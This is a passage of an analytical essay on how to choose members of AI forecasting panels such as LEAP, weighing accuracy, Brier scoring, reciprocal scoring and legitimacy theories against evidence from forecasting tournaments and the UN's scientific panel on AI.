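Superforecasters' forecasts were also close to the experts', with no statistically distinguishable difference on 69% of them. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. A few gaps were large. The median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. Superforecasters were more optimistic about AI-discovered drugs, which they expected to make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, compared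 with the experts' 25%.

The public differs more. It expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. The median forecast for the share of US work hours that AI would assist with in 2030 was 10% among the public and 18% among experts. Still, a randomly chosen expert forecasts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time on average. For bell-shaped distributions of equal width, that is a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The gap for work hours is about 0.5, so some questions do meet the second condition.

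Heads of AI laboratories expect faster progress than the experts do. Murphy and colleagues collected statements by several of them that imply human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance that a "rapid progress" scenario, the closest match to those claims, would best describe AI at the end of 2030. The public gave it 26%, although it forecast slower progress than the experts elsewhere. The laboratory heads did not answer LEAP's questions, so their difference from the experts can't be measured in the same way as the public's.

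The truth may therefore lie between the forecasts of the public and the laboratory heads, as the experts' forecasts do. But the third condition depends on outcomes, and the early ones have not fallen in the middle. In LEAP's fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the percentage is rough. Even so, the experts' figure for 2026 was at least 19 points too low, and adding slower forecasts from the public would have increased the error.

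The eighth wave, in spring 2026, shows how members responded to events like this. The Forecasting Research Institute again asked for AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium". Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which halved the gap between the two groups in nine months. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The survey also asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

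Participants in that wave also forecast the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long it would take a human expert. The three groups were chosen for very different reasons, but their medians were almost the same, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record can only rise, so the public's median was already too low. The other two medians were less than half an hour above the record, with more than seven months of the year left.

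### What happened in the 2022 tournament

An older project already has more scored forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. Three were language models' scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (an exam across many subjects) and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

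| Result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each result is treated as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, although the list contains only events that happened, so low probabilities always scored badly. Giving the two groups equal weight would have scored 0.695, less than 1% better than the average of 0.70 from picking one group at random. Both groups were wrong in the same direction, as in the bottom row of the table for crowds of eight.

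Superforecasters and experts were also wrong in the same direction on climate technology, this time by expecting too much progress, though the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

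An organiser in 2022 who relied only on superforecasters because of their track records would have done worse on AI, and one who relied only on experts would have done worse on climate technology. A mixed panel would at least have hedged against choosing the wrong group, though it wouldn't have removed errors that both groups shared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

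Combining individuals was much more useful than combining groups. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but the medians did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Such rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a member who extended trends might have helped this panel more than another expert or superforecaster.

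### One question, and who could have improved the answer

LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems shows how these findings apply to a single forecast. It had deadlines at the end of 2027 and 2030, as well as the one in 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day.

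A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

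On a yes, the experts' median forecast of 60% for 2040 scores 0.16. They gave lower probabilities for 2030, with these Brier scores:

| Forecast for 2030 | Score on a yes | Score on a no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (lower quartile) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% (upper quartile) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the 2040 question resolves as yes, which now looks very likely, a new member could have improved the panel's score only by giving a forecast above the panel's mean. For example, adding someone who says 81%, the experts' upper quartile, to a panel of ten with a mean of 60% would raise the mean to 61.9% and improve the score from 0.160 to 0.145. The new member's discipline, country or party would have helped only by making a higher forecast more likely.

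Adding superforecasters as a group would not have improved the 2030 forecast, because their median was 20.5% and the experts' was 20.4%. But one superforecaster, Dan Mayland, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He told the Forecasting Research Institute in an interview that the biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had suggested that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. A different company produced the solution about 20 months after the remark. Mayland supposed that other members had either not seen the remark or given it less weight. His forecast differed from the median because of a piece of information and his judgment about its source, which is a simple example of cognitive diversity.

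The answer to LEAP's question is yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found. The institute set the problems and offers $1 million for each. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without the AI.

Mayland took this to mean that Clay's conditions for the prize apply: a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. He therefore gave 2027 a 2% chance. He will probably be right, because even if OpenAI's September 2026 announcement had counted as publication, the two years would not end until September 2028. In that case, a member who foresaw the mathematics perfectly and gave 2027 a 90% chance would score 0.81, while Mayland would score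 0.0004 (lower is better) because he had read the rules.

The outcome for the 2030 deadline is harder to predict. Clay took seven years after publication to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, and the same delay would now run until at least 2033. On 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but it also said that the path to rigorous human understanding would be arduous and defended Clay's unhurried evaluation of solutions. LEAP's wording doesn't mention the prize and requires a report that a solution exists, so the Forecasting Research Institute could perhaps resolve the question sooner. If it waits for the prize and Clay is slow, the sceptics who gave a 10% probability for 2030 will score very well even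 though the event they doubted happened in 2026.

These results don't justify recruiting more optimists to AI panels. When an event happens, the people who gave it the highest probability score best, even if they would have given a high probability to anything. Murphy and colleagues had earlier accuracy scores for part of their public sample, and on this question the people with worse records tended to expect faster progress. The relationship was weak, with no correlation above 0.27 on any question, but selecting members of the public by their records would, if anything, have produced a lower forecast and a worse score. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament add little independent support for recruiting optimists, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. On hydrogen and carbon capture, the optimists made the largest errors.

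## Questions that resolve too late to be scored

LEAP's forecasts for 2026 are already earning scores, but policymakers will have to act on its forecasts for 2040 long before anyone can check them. That delay gives rise to an argument against choosing members by accuracy alone:

1. A member should earn a seat only by improving the panel's scored accuracy.
2. Many of the AI questions that matter most to policy resolve in 2040 or later, or never.
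3. On those questions, scores therefore can't tell an organiser whom to choose.
4. So something else must decide who sits on the panel.

A supporter of the legitimacy rationale can then propose that public acceptance should decide.

Step 1 is attractive because outsiders can check a score. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) points out that forecasters need a public record to gain credibility, while experts can rely on publications and job titles. A policymaker may therefore do better with the top-scoring forecaster than with an average expert, even if the best expert, whom nobody can identify, would beat both. But the article also quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on Britain's response to COVID-19. He reports that the government adviser Dominic Cummings said some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on, rather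 than forecasts. Brier scores don't measure the value of such explanations, so "only" in step 1 is too strong for a panel that also publishes its members' reasons.

Step 2 is right, and it applies to more than questions with distant deadlines. Three years after the 2022 tournament, 134 of its 172 questions still had no known outcome, and the next group resolves in 2030. Other questions will never resolve. To learn how many deaths a mask mandate prevents, one would have to observe the same country with and without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes LEAP's ninth wave, which included questions about several risks under specific scenarios for AI progress. If a scenario doesn't happen, no one can score the forecasts that assumed it.

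Some questions with distant deadlines, such as whether an event will happen by 2040, can resolve as yes at any time but as no only at the deadline. Suppose a panel answers twenty such questions, of which five resolve as yes by 2030 and the other fifteen resolve as no at the deadline. One member gives every question an 80% chance, and another gives every question 25%, the actual share that resolve as yes. In 2030, on the five resolved questions, the first member's Brier score is 0.04 and the second's is 0.56. In 2041, on all twenty, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.19. An organiser who assigned seats in 2030 based on the early results would choose the less accurate member.

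Steps 3 and 4 are weaker. Panel members answer dozens of questions, and their accuracy on some may be evidence of their accuracy on the others. The accuracy rationale also requires only that an organiser can *expect* a member to improve the forecast, so indirect evidence counts.

### Short-run accuracy as a proxy

Murphy and colleagues suggest judging forecasters by their short-run accuracy and relying on the most accurate ones for long-run forecasts. LEAP's deadlines start at the end of 2025 partly so that the Institute can see how short-run accuracy relates to long-run forecasts.

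Nobody can yet test whether people who are accurate about AI next year are also accurate about AI in 2040, but researchers can test whether accurate people hold different long-run views from everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, in the 2022 tournament, correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Choosing only the most accurate participants would therefore probably have changed the tournament's long-run forecasts very little.

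This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores came from only 38 questions. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. Luck in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero. If skill accounts for half of the variance in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as about 0.21. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it needs 17 to 20 months to ask 100, and longer for them to resolve.

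Skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over to AI either. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail for AI, and that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, a few months before OpenAI's system solved one. Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI is a special case, and one-year forecasts have sometimes gone well. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two more. It was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, apparently in part because some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend.

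Short-run scores are most useful for screening out weak forecasters. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in the 2022 tournament, a gap too large to be luck. The best and worst of the tournament's own groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so an organiser can learn almost nothing from that gap about whom to trust on questions about 2040. When the questions due in 2030 resolve, organisers can at least check whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight.

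### Scoring members against other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring does not use outcomes. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person for predicting another group's median forecast. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers could agree without doing any research. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, for example, three forecasters could all answer zero and all win the prize. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if at least one forecaster always does the research, the others know this, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

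Their experiment used questions with real outcomes to check the results. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures, for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, and a second, the reciprocal group, for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The rest entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

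So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as real outcomes do. The experiment didn't test whether it picks out the right people for a panel, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it would. Let d be a candidate's error and e the panel's. The distance between their forecasts is d − e, and its expected square is

E[d²] − 2·E[ed] + E[e²].

Because of the middle term, a candidate scores better if she makes the same mistakes as the panel, whereas E[ed] counts against her in the test for whether a newcomer improves the panel's mean. The panel of ten typically misses by 10 points. The economist, who typically misses by 12 with a correlation of 0.9, has an expected squared distance from the panel of 144 − 216 + 100 = 28. For the hobbyist, who typically misses by 20 with a correlation of 0.3, it is 400 − 120 + 100 = 380. The economist scores much better, although adding her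 would make the panel's forecast worse and adding the hobbyist would make it better.

The hobbyist could win the prize by predicting the panel's view instead of giving her own, but then her view would never reach the aggregate. Under reciprocal scoring, Mayland would have scored better by ignoring Hassabis's remark and giving about 20% for a Millennium solution by 2030, like everyone else. Karger and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend large teams that share information. If each member of another team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, a team of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time. But a team of 12, the size they used in a separate study of COVID-19 policies, would miss it 28% of the time.

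An organiser can partly avoid this problem by asking each member for their own forecast and a prediction of the panel's. The prediction shows whether a member who disagrees with the panel understands its view. Neither answer would reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

### Judging the written reasons

Human judges and language models decide who wins LEAP's prizes for written rationales. The Institute keeps the judging criteria secret to prevent gaming, so outsiders can't check them.

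A judge who reads a forecaster's reasons can catch some mistakes years before a question resolves, such as a misread rule or an ignored trend. Reasons also reveal cognitive diversity that the forecasts alone don't show. In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people whose forecasts pointed the same way disagreed deeply in their explanations. Two panel members who both say 20% for different reasons may react very differently to the next piece of news, but an organiser who saw only their forecasts would think one of them redundant.

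It is much harder to judge which of two competent arguments about 2040 is right. In the 2022 tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and neither side materially changed the other's mind. So a judge's marks for persuasiveness will probably depend on which side she started on. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and co-authors, 2022) proposes testing how well forecasters predict their peers' judgments, including how insightful those peers find an explanation. This would show whether a panel member knows what her peers find convincing, but they could all be convinced by a bad argument.

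### When the panel decides what happened

Another way to make a vague question scorable is to have the panel judge the outcome. LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents were asked to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

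Murphy and colleagues first reported the average expert's answer of 23% for rapid progress as the chance that it would happen. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

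The pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the paper had run together:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text reported the results as answers to this.
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? A footnote described the question this way.
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? This is what the survey asked.

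Even a perfectly logical expert would give different answers to these two questions. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, which is her best answer because LEAP scores this question by squared error. An expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely, while one who trusted the panel completely would believe it was 23% likely. Readers can't use the published average to tell which belief lay behind the answers. Some members may also have misread the question, as titotal reports that one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted doing.

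The Institute had corrected the paper by early December 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The public's 26% is also a forecast of a vote, so it is poor evidence that the public thinks rapid progress more likely than experts do. The Institute's researchers told titotal that they wanted a question they could score, and that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but recommended asking panellists directly how likely each scenario is and adding separate questions that the Institute can score.

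The panel still influences the answer after the wording is corrected. OpenAI's system solved a Millennium problem in 2026, which already goes well beyond the slow scenario's account of science, but progress in other areas may be slower. Suppose the evidence in 2030 is similarly mixed, and 60% of industry members call progress rapid but only 20% of economists do. A panel with equal numbers of each would return 40%, and one with three economists for every industry member would return 30%. A member who had forecast 30% would be 10 points out on the first panel and exactly right on the second, although AI progress would be the same in both cases. Recruitment therefore changes the outcome as well as the forecasts, and so do departures. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

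In the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. Asking for a probability removes the confusion with vote shares, and the panel's make-up now matters only if the vote is close. But the Institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years from 2025, so someone will have to keep the panel going or reconvene it to hold either vote.

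### Filling seats without a score

The delay in scoring makes it easier to choose panel members for legitimacy without losing expected accuracy. If two candidates have both passed a short-run screen and the organiser can't tell which would do better on 2040, choosing the one more people will accept doesn't lower the panel's expected accuracy. But the lack of a score for 2040 doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a seat. Choosing for legitimacy requires a separate reason why acceptance matters, and would require the same reason if every question resolved tomorrow. The case for legitimacy is stronger when the panel votes on what happened, because its members then act as judges as well as forecasters. The Institute could avoid this by giving the vote to a separate body, though it would still have to decide who sits on that body.

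A better case for including several models of AI progress rests on accuracy alone. Suppose two models put the chance of an event by 2040 at 20% and 60%, and nobody has grounds to prefer either. Picking one at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.40 if the event happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. Averaging them gives 40%, which scores 0.36 or 0.16. The improvement is 0.04 either way, so the organiser can count on it without waiting for the outcome. The improvement may disappear if she has good reason to trust one model much more than the other, and the argument doesn't justify adding a model that nobody finds credible. It does support recruiting people who use different models, whatever their nationality or politics.

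Every panel should be modest about its long-range forecasts, so the need for modesty doesn't help an organiser decide whom to invite. A panel of superforecasters and a panel drawn from sixty countries would both be untested on forecasts for 2040, and either should say so beside its published forecast.

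## What legitimacy means for a forecast

Advocates of diverse panels use "legitimacy", "trust" and "credibility" almost interchangeably, but a panel can have one without the others. The reason to care about public acceptance of a panel depends on the kind of acceptance.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a panel is fair and entitled to be heard. Researchers measure it with surveys. A panel has normative legitimacy if it is in fact fair and entitled to be heard, whatever people believe. Trust is a willingness to rely on the panel, and trustworthiness is the competence and honesty that would make relying on it sensible. Credibility applies to forecasts as well as forecasters, and a forecast is credible to someone who finds it believable.

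Suppose a hedge fund with an excellent record sells its AI forecasts to a finance ministry. The ministry trusts the fund, probably with good reason, but citizens could fairly object if the ministry secretly used the fund's advice to set school budgets. A citizen might also agree that a lottery is a fair way to pick a panel and still think the panel's forecast for 2040 is worthless. High survey ratings don't prove that a panel deserves them, since an organiser might raise them by hiding who paid for the panel.

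### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divides arguments for a government's legitimacy into input-oriented ones, about whether citizens take part and whether the government responds to them, and output-oriented ones, about how well its policies work. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* matches input to Lincoln's government "by the people" and output to government "for the people". Later scholars added throughput, the quality of the process between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

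For a forecasting panel, input is how much say the people affected by a forecast have over which questions the panel answers and who answers them. LEAP has a little of this, because members of the US public also answer its surveys. Throughput covers how the organiser recruits members, weights their answers and handles conflicts of interest. Output is mostly how accurate the forecasts are when scored, but it also includes any improvement in the decisions people base on them.

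Schmidt and Wood report that scholars often let input and output offset each other, so that good results can excuse low participation and vice versa. They do not allow throughput, the quality of the process, to replace either, though a bad process can discredit good results. This is a problem for forecasts about 2040, because readers have little but the process to judge, and even a flawless process can't substitute for results.

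The criteria for throughput can also conflict. LEAP keeps secret how it judges written rationales, which may make the prizes fairer but also makes them less transparent.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Another framework is based on how users judge scientific information. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management on the US Great Plains, forecasts of the El Niño climate pattern, international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that decision-makers act on information only if they find it sufficiently credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if it meets the user's standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy, salient if it bears on a choice the user faces, and legitimate if it comes from a process the user regards as unbiased, fair and attentive to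 different people's values and concerns. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article, makes the same argument and emphasizes improving all three together.

All three are perceptions, so they vary with the audience. LEAP's forecast of AI-assisted work hours may be credible to a US labour official because economists contributed to it, and salient because she is planning training courses. A Kenyan minister may find it just as credible but have no use for a figure about American workers. A trade unionist may find it credible and salient but object that it isn't legitimate because nobody asked the people who do the work.

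According to Cash and colleagues, people may ignore information that falls short on one attribute even if it does well on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was intended for the countries in the biodiversity convention, but they largely ignored it because the questions it addressed didn't interest them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had a different problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries questioned its lack of scientists and perspectives from those countries.

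Improving one attribute may help or harm another. Adding scientists from developing countries can supply missing knowledge and make the process fairer, but it can reduce credibility if other users suspect the choice was political. Users who can't evaluate the science often judge it by who took part, so diversity may affect credibility as well as legitimacy. Credibility can change later, once users can check whether the scientists were right.

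These conclusions come mainly from environmental case studies, and nobody has measured the thresholds. The wider evidence is no stronger. *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the relevant work consisted of case studies and opinion pieces.

### Does a forecast need legitimacy at all?

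Unlike a court or a parliament, a forecasting panel can't compel people who disagree with it. If it puts the chance of an event at 60%, readers can ignore the forecast, and the same 60% from a different panel would earn the same Brier score. One view is therefore that a forecast only needs to be accurate, and that it doesn't matter whether the forecasters represent the public.

The argument is convincing once someone has settled the question and the scoring rule. But settling them involves choices that accuracy can't decide.

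The choice of questions is one example. LEAP's questions about work hours and ride-hailing concern the United States. An organiser in Nairobi would probably have asked the members about something else, though the US focus doesn't make their answers less accurate.

Definitions also involve values. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that a United Nations (UN) panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio argues that policies based on the panel's report will also leave these people out. If a forecasting panel had to predict "harms caused by AI", its definition would determine whether harm from a company's reckless decision to release a product counted.

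Organisers also have to decide which errors matter most. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas examines this problem as inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Toxicologists who test whether dioxins give rats cancer must choose a standard of statistical significance. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors. False alarms lead to needless regulation, while missed dangers harm public health. Douglas argues that scientists therefore need ethical values to choose the standard, and even to classify a borderline tissue sample.

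Forecasters have an unusually good reply to the argument from inductive risk. Henschen recounts in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. A 95% chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for mice but not for children, and a scientist who reports the 95% can leave that choice to others. Richard Rudner had already argued that assigning a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. Douglas adds that denying this leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. Henschen thinks neither objection succeeds, although he doesn't endorse Jeffrey's position.

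Members of a forecasting panel already do what Jeffrey recommends, which is to report their probabilities and let the people who use the forecast decide how cautious to be. Under a proper scoring rule, this gives them their best expected score.

The organiser can't avoid value judgements so easily, because she chooses the scoring rule. Suppose a decision-maker takes a precaution whenever the forecast p is above some threshold c. A needless precaution costs her c, and failing to take a necessary one costs her 1 − c, which makes c the right threshold for her. Now average her loss over every threshold from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each:

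if the event doesn't happen, ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

if the event happens, ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

Each result is half the Brier score, so ranking forecasters by Brier score ranks them by their usefulness to an imaginary population of decision-makers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

People who plan for disasters have much lower thresholds for acting. Suppose a panel considers 100 possible disasters, of which one happens. One member gives each a 0.3% chance and another gives each 3%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.0099 against 0.0103. But a planner who can spend $1 million on each threat to prevent a loss of $200 million should act whenever the chance is above 0.5%. She would never act if she followed the first member, and would lose $200 million, whereas she would spend $100 million acting on every threat if she followed the second. A proper scoring rule with enough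 extra weight on thresholds below 1% would rank the second member higher, but deciding whether to use one means deciding whose losses count.

So there is a good case for consulting a wide range of people about questions, definitions and scoring rules. This isn't a reason for them all to make forecasts, since one group can write the questions and another can answer them. The two jobs are harder to separate when a panel votes on what happened, as LEAP's members will at the end of 2030.

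### Expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that knowing best doesn't entitle anyone to rule. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what is wrong with your knee, but her right to operate comes mainly from your consent.

Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis for its authority. He proposes a justification that every "qualified" point of view can accept. Qualified views include many that are mistaken, but not ones that are crazy or vicious. For example, even if Catholic doctrine is true, atheists can reasonably doubt it, so a government can't use it to justify coercing them.

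Accuracy still matters to Estlund. A coin flip would treat all voters equally, but few people would accept one instead of an election, because they also want a procedure that tends to reach good decisions. He compares democracy to trial by jury. After a properly conducted trial, a vigilante has no right to punish an acquitted defendant, even if the jury was wrong. But trials have this moral force only because they are reasonably good at finding the truth. Estlund therefore favours the most accurate procedure among those that all qualified points of view can accept.

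Estlund debated this with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006). In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund rejects the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. Caplan replies that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also thinks Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The charge has some force, since much depends on who decides which views are qualified, and Estlund concedes that drawing the boundary would take work.

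Estlund's argument requires very little of a panel that only gives advice. He says we may each use whatever sources we think best to form our own opinions about justice, even if others reject those sources. A minister who reads a forecast to make up her mind is doing much the same.

If a law suspended the training of large AI models whenever a panel put the risk of catastrophe above 5%, though, the panel's members would have power over people who had never agreed to defer to them. The organiser would then need a selection procedure that passed Estlund's test. Choosing members by their past Brier scores would plausibly pass, because anyone can check the scores without sharing the forecasters' politics or religion. But a critic could reasonably doubt that success at geopolitical forecasting carries over to AI, given how badly superforecasters did on AI in the 2022 tournament.

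She could also suspect that the chosen members share a bias nobody has checked for. Estlund raises this worry about educated voters. Even after researchers control for race, class, gender and religion, some other trait that accompanies education might distort these voters' judgement. LEAP doesn't weight its experts by political party, so a critic could cite partisan bias as an example.

### Inclusion as a route to better answers

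The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends inclusion on nearly opposite grounds. *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore 2012) argues that the collective intelligence of a democracy depends more on its members' cognitive diversity than on their individual ability. *Democratic Reason* adds that if including more people increases this diversity, then "more is bound to be smarter", other things being equal. Landemore's claim that democracy is likely to make better decisions than a council of experts is stronger than Estlund's, which requires only that democracy be better than chance and acceptable to all qualified points of view.

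According to *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), her argument rests heavily on Hong and Page's work, so Thompson's criticisms of their theorem apply to it too. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* also shows that the theorem's assumptions can't all hold when a group has only two options, as deliberative assemblies often do. The theorem assumes that solvers never move to a worse option, so anyone who starts at the better option stays there. A solver who could also move from the worse option to the better one would always find the best answer, which the theorem rules out. Every solver who starts at the worse option must therefore stay there, so no solver can improve on another's answer.

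This result removes one of the main reasons for extending Landemore's argument from search problems to yes-or-no votes. It doesn't show that diverse panels forecast badly, because a probability forecast isn't a choice between two options.

Applied to a forecasting panel, Landemore's argument is a version of the accuracy rationale. It assumes that other things are equal, which is rarely true when a panel has a fixed number of seats. The argument may work better for writing questions, because people with different experience can point out missing topics and ambiguous terms, and the group can keep the good suggestions and drop the rest.

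Evidence that a small elite forecasts best would therefore remove Landemore's reason for a more inclusive panel, but Estlund could accept that evidence and still deny that the elite's forecasts should bind anyone.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a useful test of these ideas because legitimacy shaped its design. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 for their expertise in AI and related fields, range of disciplines, and balance of geography and gender, and gave some weight to governments' nominations.

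The panel has 19 women and 21 men. IISD lists the 40 members as coming from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one from every other country. Eight members, or 20%, come from African countries, while LEAP's target for everywhere outside North America, Europe and Asia is 3%.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that in February 2026 the Assembly approved the whole list of panel members by 117 to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no recorded vote.

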